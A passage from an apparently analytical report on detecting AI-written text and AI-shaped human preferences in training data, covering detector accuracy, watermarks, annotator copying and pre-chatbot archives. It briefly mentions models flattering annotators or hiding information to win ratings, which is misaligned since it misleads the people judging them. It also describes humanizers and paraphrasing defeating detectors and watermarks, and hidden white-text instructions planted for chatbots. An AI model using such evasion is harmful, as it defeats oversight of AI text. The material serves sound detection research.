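| AI passages imitating an author | 90% | 89% | Epoch AI |
| Peer reviews written by AI | 98% | 96% | Saha and colleagues |
| Human peer reviews polished by AI | 3% | 3% | Saha and colleagues |
| Human abstracts from 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% | Karr and colleagues |
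| The same abstracts reworded by AI | 64% | 38% | Karr and colleagues |
| New abstracts AI wrote from the same articles | 97% | 84% | Karr and colleagues |

The gap between 3% and 64% for edited human text probably comes from the amount of editing. Saha's team told the models to preserve the content and structure, discarded any review that grew by more than a quarter, and counted only verdicts of "AI", not "mixed". Karr's team asked for better prose that sounded more human. Saha's team also found that models sometimes added points when they had access to the paper under review or weren't told to preserve content. In those cases, Pangram and GPTZero classified the result as AI significantly more often.

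Whether it is a mistake to flag AI-edited text depends on why the text is being checked. A university that allows students to polish their essays with AI would accuse innocent people if it treated a flag as evidence of cheating. But a developer who wants human phrasing would be right to reject the same essay, since much of the phrasing is the model's.

Studies disagree on how well detectors catch AI text rewritten by humanizers, which are programs designed to make it pass as human. After Karr's team ran its AI abstracts through a humanizer called Undetectable AI, Pangram and GPTZero flagged less than 4% of them overall. Jabarian and Imas used a different humanizer, StealthGPT, and Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. These results go out of date quickly because humanizers and detectors keep changing. Evasion is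 probably a bigger problem for labels than for web pages, since an annotator who could lose her job has a stronger reason to hide AI use than the owner of a restaurant's website.

Two good detectors can give different estimates of AI use even when no one tries to evade them. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled AI, and GPTZero labelled 392 of them AI or mixed. The two detectors agreed on 490 of another 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human. In this sample, an estimate of AI use based on GPTZero would therefore have been about a fifth lower than one based on Pangram.

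### False alarms for particular writers

A detector can have a low average false alarm rate but a high one for some groups. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) argues that academic prose in a second language has recurring features that make it predictable, so a detector based on predictability could mistake it for AI text.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) found no such bias in a large set of applications to an American master's programme in public policy. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from only 0.8% of people who applied before ChatGPT was released, and the rate was no higher for international applicants or those who had taken an English test. But applicants to a competitive programme taught in English write English better than most learners, so weaker writers could still be at risk of being wrongly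 flagged.

Detectors do worse in some languages other than English. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that Originality.ai wrongly flagged 8% of human-written Arabic articles as AI, and ZeroGPT flagged 38%. After Mistral or Gemma-3 slightly polished the articles, Originality.ai classified 88% of them as AI. A developer who filtered an Arabic crawl with these detectors could lose much of its human writing, and less human writing is available in Arabic than in English.

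Differences between fields are harder to interpret. Among the abstracts from 2023 to 2025 that Karr and colleagues collected, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Texts with many long or academic words tended to score higher, but a long-standing difference in style doesn't explain the gap, because Pangram flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, including those in theology. Either theologians now use AI more than chemists do, or their unaided writing has changed.

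### How well people recognise AI text

Isley and colleagues also asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI. Measured against GPTZero's labels, the officers' AUROC was 0.70. The labels matched their judgment for 70% of the essays they thought were probably human and 68% of those they thought were probably AI. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. Since nobody knew for certain who had written the essays, these figures measure agreement with GPTZero and may slightly understate the officers' skill.

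The officers had long experience of reading essays, but not necessarily of using chatbots, which may matter more for detecting AI text. Jabarian and Imas cite a 2025 study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, which found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing detect AI text accurately. A developer could hire such people to check a detector on a few hundred pages, though not to read a whole crawl. But their skill comes from heavy exposure to AI prose, so they may be a poor source of independent judgements of quality.

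### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 recent pages, 35% of them AI text, and her detector removes 90% of the AI pages and 1% of the human ones.

| | AI pages | Human pages |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 3,500 | 6,500 |
| Removed | 3,150 | 65 |
| Kept | 350 | 6,435 |

She keeps 6,785 pages, and 350 / 6,785, or about 5%, are still AI text. With the earlier symbols s for the synthetic share, h for the fraction of AI pages caught and m for the fraction of human pages wrongly flagged, the share after filtering is

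s × (1 − h) / (s × (1 − h) + (1 − s) × (1 − m)).

In the regression formula from Dohmatob's team, the lowest error achievable by adding data depends on the square of the synthetic share, so cutting the share from 35% to 5% lowers that minimum by a factor of about 46. The calculation assumes that the AI pages that remain are as faulty as the ones removed. The remaining pages are more likely to read like human writing, so their style may do less harm, but passing a detector doesn't make their facts more accurate.

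False alarms matter less when a developer filters training data than when a university or conference accuses someone of using AI. Saha and colleagues point out that a false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 75 wrongful accusations at a conference with 75,000 reviews. A developer who wrongly discards 65 of 6,500 human-written pages loses very little, unless those pages are concentrated in a rare dialect or subject. The developer can therefore use a lower cut-off, which catches more AI text.

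Filtering is less worthwhile when a source contains little AI text. If only 1% of the 10,000 pages were AI-generated, the same detector would remove 90 AI-generated pages and 99 human-written ones, so more than half of the pages it removed would be human-written.

Human pages edited with AI are a bigger problem for the filter than pages written by AI. Suppose chatbots had polished 2,000 of the 6,500 human pages. If the detector flagged 3% of those, as in Saha's test, the developer would keep 1,940 of them. Together with the 350 AI pages, they would make up about a third of her filtered collection. If the detector flagged 64%, the rate Karr's team found for heavier rewording, she would keep 720.

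### The limit on any detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that the difference between human and AI text limits how well any detector can perform. They measure this difference by total variation distance (TV), the largest gap, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human text falls in the set and the probability that an AI text does. TV is 0 if people and the model write the same things equally often, and 1 if they never write the same thing.

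In an example used earlier, people complete a sentence with "bright" 50% of the time and a model does so 90% of the time. For that one choice, TV is 0.4. A detector that flags every "bright" catches 90% of the AI sentences and wrongly flags 50% of the human ones, and the difference between those two rates is also 0.4. No detector can achieve a larger difference. The share of AI text it catches is therefore at most its false alarm rate plus TV, and never more than 100%. Averaging this upper limit over all false alarm rates from 0 to 1 gives

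AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With a TV of 0.5, the best possible detector has an AUROC of at most 0.875. With a TV of 0.2, the maximum is 0.68, which is slightly worse than the admissions officers managed. The filter in the previous example, which catches 90% of AI text with a 1% false alarm rate, is possible only if TV is at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to become harder as better models came closer to human writing. In their experiments, estimates of the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text fell as GPT-2 models grew larger. But the same inequality also means that TV must be at least as large as the difference between a detector's true and false positive rates. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught all the AI passages written from short prompts and flagged no human ones, so TV was close to 1 for text like this from three 2026 models. For scientific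 imitations, Pangram caught 75%, so TV was at least about 0.75. Ordinary chatbot prose is evidently still easy to distinguish from human writing so far, despite better models, perhaps because preference training gives them a style of their own.

One reply to the theorem is that a detector can examine more than one text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that detection improves with every additional sample from the same source, as long as TV isn't zero. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC is proportional to 1/TV², so halving TV requires about four times as many.

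Suppose a model chooses "bright" 60% of the time and people choose it 50% of the time, a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1. A detector given only one choice has an AUROC of 0.55. Over 100 independent choices, the model usually uses "bright" about 60 times and a person about 50, and the AUROC rises to about 0.92. With 400 choices, it is above 0.99.

This is encouraging for social media accounts and large websites, which have many texts to pool. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) calls the original conclusion pessimistic because it ignores the number and length of the available texts. But a developer may have only one essay by a student, or one page from a small site. Pooling also assumes that all the texts come from the same kind of source. If a blogger writes some posts herself and generates others, combining them shows at most that she sometimes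 uses AI.

### When people write like models

TV also shrinks if human writing moves towards the models'. In the simplest version, a fraction c of what people write unaided is now just what a model would have written, and the rest is unchanged. The distance between human and AI text then becomes

(1 − c) × TV.

The new distance is (1 − c)TV, the same form as the earlier thermometer formula, (1 − c)e. If TV starts at 0.95 and c is 0.1, the new distance is 0.855, which is too small for any detector to catch 90% of AI text with 1% false alarms. If c is 0.5, the distance is 0.475, the highest possible AUROC is 0.86, and a detector has to pool about four times as many texts as at the original distance.

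People who pick up a few words such as "delve" are nowhere near that point, because detectors use many other features. But the tests all measured false alarms on writing from before ChatGPT, since researchers can't be sure that later writing is human. So nobody knows how often detectors flag people who write unaided after years of reading chatbot prose. Researchers could have people write in a supervised room without AI, then compare how often detectors flag those who have used chatbots heavily and those who hardly have.

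### Marking text as the model writes it

A watermark lets a detector recognise AI text without relying on its style. In a well-known scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which Sadasivan's team describes, the software uses each token to divide the vocabulary randomly into a green list and a red list for the next token, then makes the model more likely to choose a green one. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone who knows how the lists are made can detect it by counting the green tokens.

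Suppose the watermark marks half the vocabulary as green for each token. A person who knows nothing about the lists will use about 100 green tokens in a text of 200, give or take 7. If 70% of the watermarked model's tokens are green, its text will contain about 140. Fewer than one in ten million human texts of that length would reach that number. The watermark would still work if people picked up models' favourite words and came to write like models, because people can't accidentally learn lists that change with every token.

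Rewriting text can remove its watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues had another model paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens up to five times in a row. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught 99.3% of the originals but only 9.7% of the paraphrases. Human raters gave 89% of the paraphrases high marks for grammar or text quality, and about 70% high marks for preserving the content. The team also showed that someone who queries a model many times can learn enough about the token lists its watermark uses to write text that the detector wrongly flags. Instead of watermarking, a company can store all of its model's outputs and search them for a match, but this raises privacy problems, and repeated paraphrasing reduced that method's accuracy from 100% to below 60%.

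A watermark only identifies text from models that use it. Google adds its SynthID watermark to text from its Gemini chatbot. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had developed a text watermark for ChatGPT but had not released it. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. According to Saha and colleagues, the ICML machine-learning conference used a method in 2026 that did not need a watermark built into the model. It hid instructions in white text in the papers under review, so that a chatbot given the file would put a secret mark in its review.

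Laws could make marking more common. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text to mark their output in a machine-readable form. The version adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2026, but the European Commission later proposed more time for systems already on the market. The duty doesn't cover tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied, so many texts polished with AI would remain unmarked.

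China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI content and hidden labels in file metadata. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. This matters for training data because when someone copies a chatbot's answer into a blog post, the metadata is lost, but a watermark in the choice of words remains.

### Checking labels that are only a choice

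Text detectors and watermarks can't show whether AI chose the better of two answers when the only record is a click, because a click contains no text. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares annotators with each other. Its method is a form of peer prediction, which judges an annotator's answers by how well they match other people's, without an answer key.

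Scoring annotators by how often they agree would reward copying a model, so the developer has a model answer the questions and groups them by its answers. Within each group, an annotator gains a point if her answer matches another annotator's answer to the same question, and loses a point if it matches the other annotator's answer to a different question in the group. Her score is the average of these points.

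For example, among comparisons in which GPT-4 chose answer A, 80% of people might choose A in half of them and 40% in the other half.

| Pair of annotators | Match on the same question | Match on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest annotators | 60% | 52% | 0.08 |
| One honest, one copying GPT-4 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Both copying GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One honest, one honest with the opposite taste | 40% | 48% | −0.08 |

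Honest annotators score above zero because they respond to something in the questions that GPT-4's answer doesn't capture. Copiers add nothing to GPT-4's answer, however often they agree. In the last row, an honest person with unusual taste scores worse than a copier, so a developer who dismissed everyone with a low score would also remove rare preferences. Zhang's team doesn't test this risk.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on sets of real labels by replacing some of the annotators with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, while others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. On a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between AI answers, the method separated cheaters from the original annotators with an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for the alternatives. On three sets of labels for offensive comments, it scored 0.85 to 0.94, but the best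 alternative was nearly as good.

An AUROC of 0.85 is useful but far from conclusive. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly dismissed 5% of the original annotators would catch only about 43% of the cheaters. Some of the original annotators may also have cheated, in which case the AUROC would understate how well the method works.

The method also works less well if the developer checks against a different model from the one the annotators copied. Answers from two models can share patterns that neither model fully accounts for, and copiers then earn points for those patterns. The method's guarantee against copying covers people who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess on others. It covers people who combine their own opinion with a chatbot's only if the developer's model accounts for almost everything the chatbots' answers have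 in common, which it didn't in Zhang's tests.

Records of how people work can add evidence. Xu and Malkin used copying and pasting as a sign of AI use, and a fuller log could include every keystroke, deletion and pause. An explanation that appears all at once, or in a steady stream with no corrections, is more suspicious than one written with false starts. For the same reason, Karr and colleagues recommend a review that includes drafts and revision histories and doesn't rely on a detector's score alone.

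Keystroke records are least informative for preference data, where the whole answer may be one click. A log can record how long an annotator took and whether she left the page, but not whether she checked a chatbot on her phone. Working time is also a poor indicator of AI use. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators who saw a model's suggestions worked no faster than the others.

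### Borrowed ideas in a person's own words

Most detectors respond to wording, so a person who takes a chatbot's outline and writes every sentence herself can get an AI score of zero. Karr and colleagues stress that their results concern traces of AI in the prose and don't show who came up with the ideas.

*IdeaLens* (2026) describes a detector designed to recognise AI ideas rather than AI wording. In one test, models repeatedly edited 4,145 human drafts until almost every word was the models', though the ideas were still the writers'. IdeaLens flagged at most 0.6% of the drafts at any stage, while Pangram's detector eventually flagged 48.5%. In a test on peer reviews, IdeaLens gave an average score of 77.1 out of 100 to reviews that a model wrote from the paper alone, 68.5 to those a model wrote from a person's notes, and 4.1 to human reviews that a model had polished. It also gave intermediate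 scores to research papers that people had written from a model's idea.

Some borrowed ideas are therefore detectable, at least on average across many texts. But a high score only shows that the ideas resemble a model's, and people can reach the same ideas independently. If two students write the same paragraph on banning cars from city centres, one using her own argument and the other using a chatbot's, a detector that analyses only the text must give both the same score. Two annotators who click on the same answer would also be indistinguishable from that answer alone, even if one would always have chosen it and the other learned to prefer it from a model.

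## Telling a model-shaped preference from an independent one

Comparing groups of people, or the same people at different times, can show whether preferences have changed and sometimes why. These comparisons don't determine whether developers should treat the changed preferences as mistakes.

### Two reasons for rising approval

Suppose a panel gave a chatbot's answers an average of 60 out of 100 in 2024, and a similar panel gives its successor 70 in 2026. The new model may be better, or it may be no better and people have got used to the way chatbots write. Both explanations fit the averages equally well, so approval ratings alone can't show which is right.

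The models and the judges changed at the same time, so the developer has only two of the four numbers she needs.

| | Judges of 2024 | Judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model of 2024 | 60 | Missing, but she can still collect it |
| Model of 2026 | Missing, and too late to collect | 70 |

To check whether the judges have become more generous, the developer can ask the judges of 2026 to rate saved answers from the old model. If they give those answers 70 as well, they have become more generous, and the new model is no better by their standards. If they give them 60, the new model is better by the standards of 2026, but those standards may have changed. People who have spent two years reading the new style may find the old one dated, whereas the judges of 2024 might have given both models 60. To find out whether the standards have changed, the developer has to estimate how people without those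 two years of exposure would rate the new model.

### Estimating feedback from three successive models

Under strict assumptions, a developer can measure a model's influence just by watching how its predictions change when she retrains it. Hardt's method uses his earlier formula, in which people's average response is a stable signal plus β times the model's prediction. If a stands for the stable, independent part, retraining on those responses gives

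f_(t+1) = a + β × f_t.

Subtracting one round from the next removes a:

f_(t+2) − f_(t+1) = β × (f_(t+1) − f_t).

The feedback strength β is therefore the second change divided by the first.

Suppose a platform predicts how many more minutes people will spend on a certain video than on an average one, and three successive models predict 0, 1 and 1.5. The predictions rise by 1 and then by 0.5, half as much, so β is 0.5. The independent part is the second prediction minus β times the first, or 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1. If the platform kept retraining, the prediction would settle at 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 minutes, of which one would come from people's own interest and one from the platform's influence.

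The method can measure a feedback loop only while the predictions are still changing. Once they have settled at 2, 2 and 2, both changes are zero and the ratio is undefined. The method is also sensitive to error. If the third prediction were 1.6, β would be 0.6 and the final prediction 2.5.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that people's own interest stays the same. If their interest can change, the predictions 0, 1 and 1.5 fit any feedback strength.

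| Feedback strength | Own interest in the first round | Own interest in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The platform may have had no influence on people who were becoming more interested, or a strong influence on people who were losing interest. Hardt acknowledges that the ratio can't isolate β in such cases without further assumptions. A fourth model would help if interest changed by the same amount every round, since it would predict 1.75 with a feedback strength of 0.5 and 2 with no feedback. But interest in a video can jump after a news story and then vanish.

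Even a correct β includes every effect the prediction has on behaviour, such as the effect of moving the video to the top of the page, so it doesn't measure changes in taste alone. If an earlier model permanently changed what people like, that change counts as part of their independent interest.

The platform can separate its own influence from changes in people's interest by running two models at once. In the second round, it could keep a random half of its visitors on the old model, which predicts 0, and give the rest the new one, which predicts 1. A news story would affect both groups alike, so if the old-model group watches for 1 extra minute and the new-model group for 1.5, the platform's influence explains the difference. If both groups watch for 1.5, people's own interest has grown.

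### Randomly assigning people to a model

Researchers can test for a lasting change in taste by randomly assigning people to models and then comparing the groups' preferences. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or another person. They then randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1% of the 529 people who had talked to a chatbot chose AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who had talked to a person.

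About 68% of the chatbot group and 62% of the other group had chosen AI to begin with, so most of the gap comes from people who talked to a person and then became more willing to do so again, rather than from people who came to prefer AI after using the chatbot.

Shi and colleagues point out that participants chose immediately after the conversation, so the effect might not last. Some participants may also have learned something about chatbots without changing what they want. People who had asked for a human partner but got a chatbot found it more supportive than they had expected. In a 28-day trial with OpenAI involving 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

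Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how people's ratings of a model's style change with exposure. They made five versions of an open Meta model, from cold and formal to very warm and friendly, by adjusting its internal activity. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more.

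Exposure to warmth made it less appealing, contrary to the rule used in the simulations described earlier, that preferences move towards whatever a model produces. But people who used the warm versions ended the month about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship than those who used the cold ones. A developer who measured demand would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from one who measured enjoyment.

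The engagement ratings covered only the version each person was using, so the conversations may have become stale without any change in people's taste. Having everyone rate the same unfamiliar transcripts at the end would help distinguish staleness from a change in taste. The participants had also used AI before, a third of them for company or emotional support in the past year. Experiments like this one measure the effect of additional exposure and can't show what people would have liked had they never used a chatbot.

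### Judges who have hardly used AI

Developers could instead recruit judges who have avoided AI, but there are fewer and fewer of them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots' answers in 2023. Before that study, 19.4% had never used a language model. By September 2025 the figure was 2.1%, or about 11 people, while daily use had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. These were online study participants, so AI use in the general public may be lower.

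The people who still avoid AI are also likely to differ from everyone else in age, occupation and attitude. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), attitude was linked to preference even though the pictures were unlabelled. Its 11,123 participants chose a favourite from 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated. Among those most negative about AI art, 47% chose an AI picture, compared with 60% of those most positive.

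Hiding the labels doesn't remove the problem because people guess who made the work. For all 50 pictures, liking a picture was correlated with believing that a human had made it. If people who avoid AI disliked a chatbot's story, they might be reacting to a suspicion about its author rather than showing an effect of their lack of exposure. Comparing them with AI users who have similar backgrounds and attitudes would help, but the two groups could still differ in ways nobody measured. Non-users also read other people's AI-assisted writing, so their exposure is low but not zero.

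### Asking today's judges about old answers

If people judge the same pair of answers again several years later, any consistent shift in their verdicts must come from the judges or their circumstances, because the answers haven't changed. The *PRISM-X* study comes close to this design, but it compared people's stated preferences over time, not their verdicts on the same answers. Kirk and colleagues showed each participant the description of good AI behaviour they had written in 2023, and 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Slightly under half edited it, usually just a little. The wish for personalised guidance was the only theme that became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

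This is some evidence that preferences can persist through a large increase in AI use. But the descriptions were only a few sentences long, and someone who asked for "clear" answers in 2023 may now mean something different by that word. People may also tend to agree with their own words.

The team trained two versions of a Llama model on the 2023 ratings, one of them personalised. In 2025, participants saw one answer from each of these, one from the original model, and one from a version given a description of the user, without knowing which was which. They preferred the two trained versions in 31.8% and 28.5% of trials, the original in 22.0%, and the version given a description in 17.7%. Preferences from 2023 therefore still helped to predict choices two years later.

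Part of what persisted may have been a preference for longer answers. The trained versions wrote longer answers, and the odds that a participant chose an answer rose by 57% with each additional 100 characters. The trained versions were also more sycophantic, and participants tended to rate sycophantic answers more highly.

A direct test would ask returning participants to repeat the comparisons they made in 2023. Researchers would have to allow for ordinary inconsistency, which is considerable. Even within a single trial, the model a participant rated highest was the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time. But random inconsistency should produce about as many switches in one direction as in the other. If participants switched 200 verdicts towards the answer that sounded more like a current chatbot and only 100 away from it, their preferences would almost certainly have changed.

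The test still wouldn't prove that AI had changed the participants' preferences. The participants would be two years older, some of the answers would be out of date, and people who had since seen better answers might have raised their standards for good reason.

### Whether any preference is independent

All these designs assume that people have an independent preference to find, but people learned their tastes from others long before AI, as discussed earlier. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people also partly construct their preferences when asked for them. They cite research in which people favoured a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Preferences can also depend on whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

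A judge with learned tastes can still check a model that did not shape those tastes. If she and the model picked up the same prejudices from the same novels, she won't notice those prejudices, but she can notice faults the model acquired elsewhere.

It is harder to know what a person would have preferred without an AI system's influence. Carroll and colleagues define that influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop when the system acts with how they would have developed if it had done nothing. A control group can show the average difference across many people, but not what any one of them would have preferred. For someone who has used chatbots since early childhood, it is hard even to describe who she would have been without them.

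### Which preferences should count

If a person's preferences have changed, developers have to decide which ones to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing and conclude that each either risks encouraging harmful influence or forbids too much.

The most cautious choice is to rely on the preferences people had before they used the model, since it can't have shaped them. But this treats every later change as an error, including changes people would welcome. A therapy chatbot that served a patient's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have outgrown. Serving the original preferences can even change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would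 push him into that life and keep him there.

Using the preferences people would have developed without AI as the baseline allows for change over time. This baseline fits the report's definition of independence well, but under it an AI tutor gets no credit for improving a student's judgement beyond what she would have reached alone.

The case for satisfying current preferences is that doing so respects the person who has them now. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order a burger. Refusing may seem disrespectful to the Alice who is now hungry. But a system can change current preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to soothe Alice's worries about her health because this satisfies her more than encouraging better habits. She ends up truly satisfied,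 though the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified. They see a similar incentive in ordinary RLHF. Annotators judge an answer after reading it, so an answer can get a higher rating by flattering them or hiding information.

One way to separate a passing urge from a considered change is to ask what a person would endorse on reflection. Kanwal and Tran include this among their constraints on AI systems. They would require a person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end, to stay below a limit. Alice might enjoy the burger but regret eating burgers for a year. But the system may also have shaped the preferences a person reflects with. Bob, whom a system turned into a conspiracy theorist in the earlier example, might sincerely endorse his conversion.

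This is a reason to judge the process that changed a preference. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. Without noticing, people stop wanting what they can't have, which differs from deliberately changing their aims or learning something new. A reader who finds only chatbot prose might similarly stop wanting anything else.

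Elster suggests that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when circumstances change back, whereas learning lasts. Researchers can test whether a preference reverses, but the result isn't decisive, because a musician can lose a trained ear without practice and a habit may persist after its cause has gone.

Kanwal and Tran turn concerns about process into rules. One says that a system should not be expected to increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences. Another limits how far those preferences move from where they would have been under some baseline. If d_t is that distance in round t, no single d_t may exceed a set maximum, and

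d_0 + d_1 + … + d_T ≤ B,

where B is the total influence allowed.

The second rule treats good and bad influence alike. Suppose the limit B is 1, and one excellent lesson permanently moves a student's preferences by 0.1. That shift is added to the sum every round, so the sum reaches the limit after ten rounds even if the system never influences her again. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the limits or the baseline, but suggest that a human tutor may be a fairer baseline for education than no intervention. They also accept that intervention may be justified where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Judging the process therefore still requires someone to decide which influences are legitimate.

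Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids choosing between a person's earlier and later selves. A system may influence someone only if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as what would happen if the system did nothing. Lessons that a student wants beforehand and values afterwards would pass. Bob's earlier and later selves disagree, so the system may not influence him. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, so a system following the rule would often do nothing.

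Which preferences a developer should rely on depends partly on what the developer wants to know. Alice's current preferences should count heavily when she orders dinner, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an assistant that spent a year shaping them is better than the one it replaced. To make that comparison, the developer needs preferences the assistant did not shape, even if the changed ones are wiser.

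### Learning to see a merit or getting used to a style

A model's influence can improve a person's judgement. Suppose a programmer prefers the shortest code she can find. Her AI assistant keeps adding a line that checks whether a file is empty, and she discovers that her own programs crash without it. She now prefers code with the check. This preference came from the model, so it fails the strict test of independence, but it makes her a better judge of code.

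Suppose a reader sees hundreds of answers from a model that end with a cheerful summary. She comes to find answers without one abrupt, although the summaries don't help her understand or remember anything. If she becomes an annotator, her choices will reward the next model for writing the summaries that the first model taught her to expect.

A randomised experiment would detect both changes but wouldn't show which was an improvement. For that, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on taste. They can run the programs with and without the check, or test what readers remember from answers with and without the summary. They can also vary the style while keeping the merit the same. If the programmer values the check for its merit, she should still value it in code by a person whose style is unfamiliar to her.

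These methods work less well for an essay on whether to ban cars from city centres. A reader who has used chatbots for a year may have come to prefer essays that give both sides equal space. She may have learned to value fairness or got used to chatbots' caution, and she could give the same reasons for her preference in either case.

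## Ways to keep an independent human reference

If developers can't tell whether readers have learned to value fairness or got used to a chatbot's caution, they can avoid the question by using judgements from before chatbots existed. Writing and judgements from that time are the simplest independent reference. But they don't cover the years since, so developers also need ways to protect new human data or to manage with less of it.

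### Text from before chatbots

One way to keep an independent human reference is to catalogue data from before the AI boom. In March 2023, John Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, set up a website that lists such data and named it after low-background steel, according to The Register (2025). Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, so after the first nuclear tests in 1945, radioactive particles in the air made new steel slightly radioactive. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors turned to older steel, often from sunken ships. One entry on the website is the Arctic Code Vault, a snapshot of the code hosted on GitHub on 2 February 2020.

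Such archives mainly protect pretraining, and they address both contamination and dependence. A page that Common Crawl saved in 2015 contains no chatbot text, and its author had never read any. The Cambridge researcher Maurice Chiodo, quoted in Futurism's *Sloppy Seconds*, calls data from before 2022 "safe, fine, clean" and everything later "dirty".

The comparison with steel is too hopeful in some ways. Lab News' *Epochs of contamination* points out that scientists needed fairly little old steel, since one battleship could supply enough for many Geiger counters, and that modern steelmaking produces clean metal. AI developers need trillions of tokens, and the AI-generated share of the web is still rising. Unlike old steel, old text also goes out of date.

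Web archives hold a lot of text. Visokay and colleagues count 194.9 billion page captures in Common Crawl's archive, 112.7 billion of them with enough text to analyse. The total includes repeat captures of the same pages and several years of crawls since ChatGPT's release. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine holds more than a trillion pages, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Libraries can add text that was never on the web. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) offers 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library, or 242 billion tokens, which is less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for all public human text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) contains eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Developers can share such text freely, but a licence doesn't show when the text was written.

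Archives can preserve web pages only if someone saves them before they disappear. Nearly 40% of the web pages available in 2013 no longer exist, according to a Pew study cited by GZERO Media. EFF reports that The New York Times has begun blocking the Internet Archive's crawler, so future researchers may lack dated copies of one of this period's better-edited sources.

Dates can also be wrong. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues warn in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* that anyone can easily change a file's date stamp. The date an outside archive saved a page is better evidence than the date on the page itself, because the owner of a 2019 blog post may have rewritten it with a chatbot in 2024.

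Burden and colleagues also worry about who holds human text from before 2022. Companies that ran email, messaging or spell-checking services then have huge private stores of it that newcomers can't collect now. The team suggests that a trusted body, such as an international organisation, could hold uncontaminated datasets and charge royalties for training on them, with cheaper or free access for non-commercial research. They think existing competition law would rarely force companies to share, because cases are slow and the requirements are hard to meet. Much of the data is also private correspondence, and the people who wrote it never agreed to publish it.

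### Models trained only on old text

Several teams have trained language models entirely on old text, which shows what models lose under such a restriction. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same design and amount of computation.

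Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy. Poor scanning may explain some of the remaining gap. In a separate test, models trained on machine-scanned pages were 30% as efficient as those trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70%.

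Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) had less text to work with in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens, going over the collection about two and a half times. It correctly answered 43.3% of a set of easy science questions, compared with 50.8% for the largest GPT-2, a 2019 model about a fifth of its size, and 55.8% for talkie.

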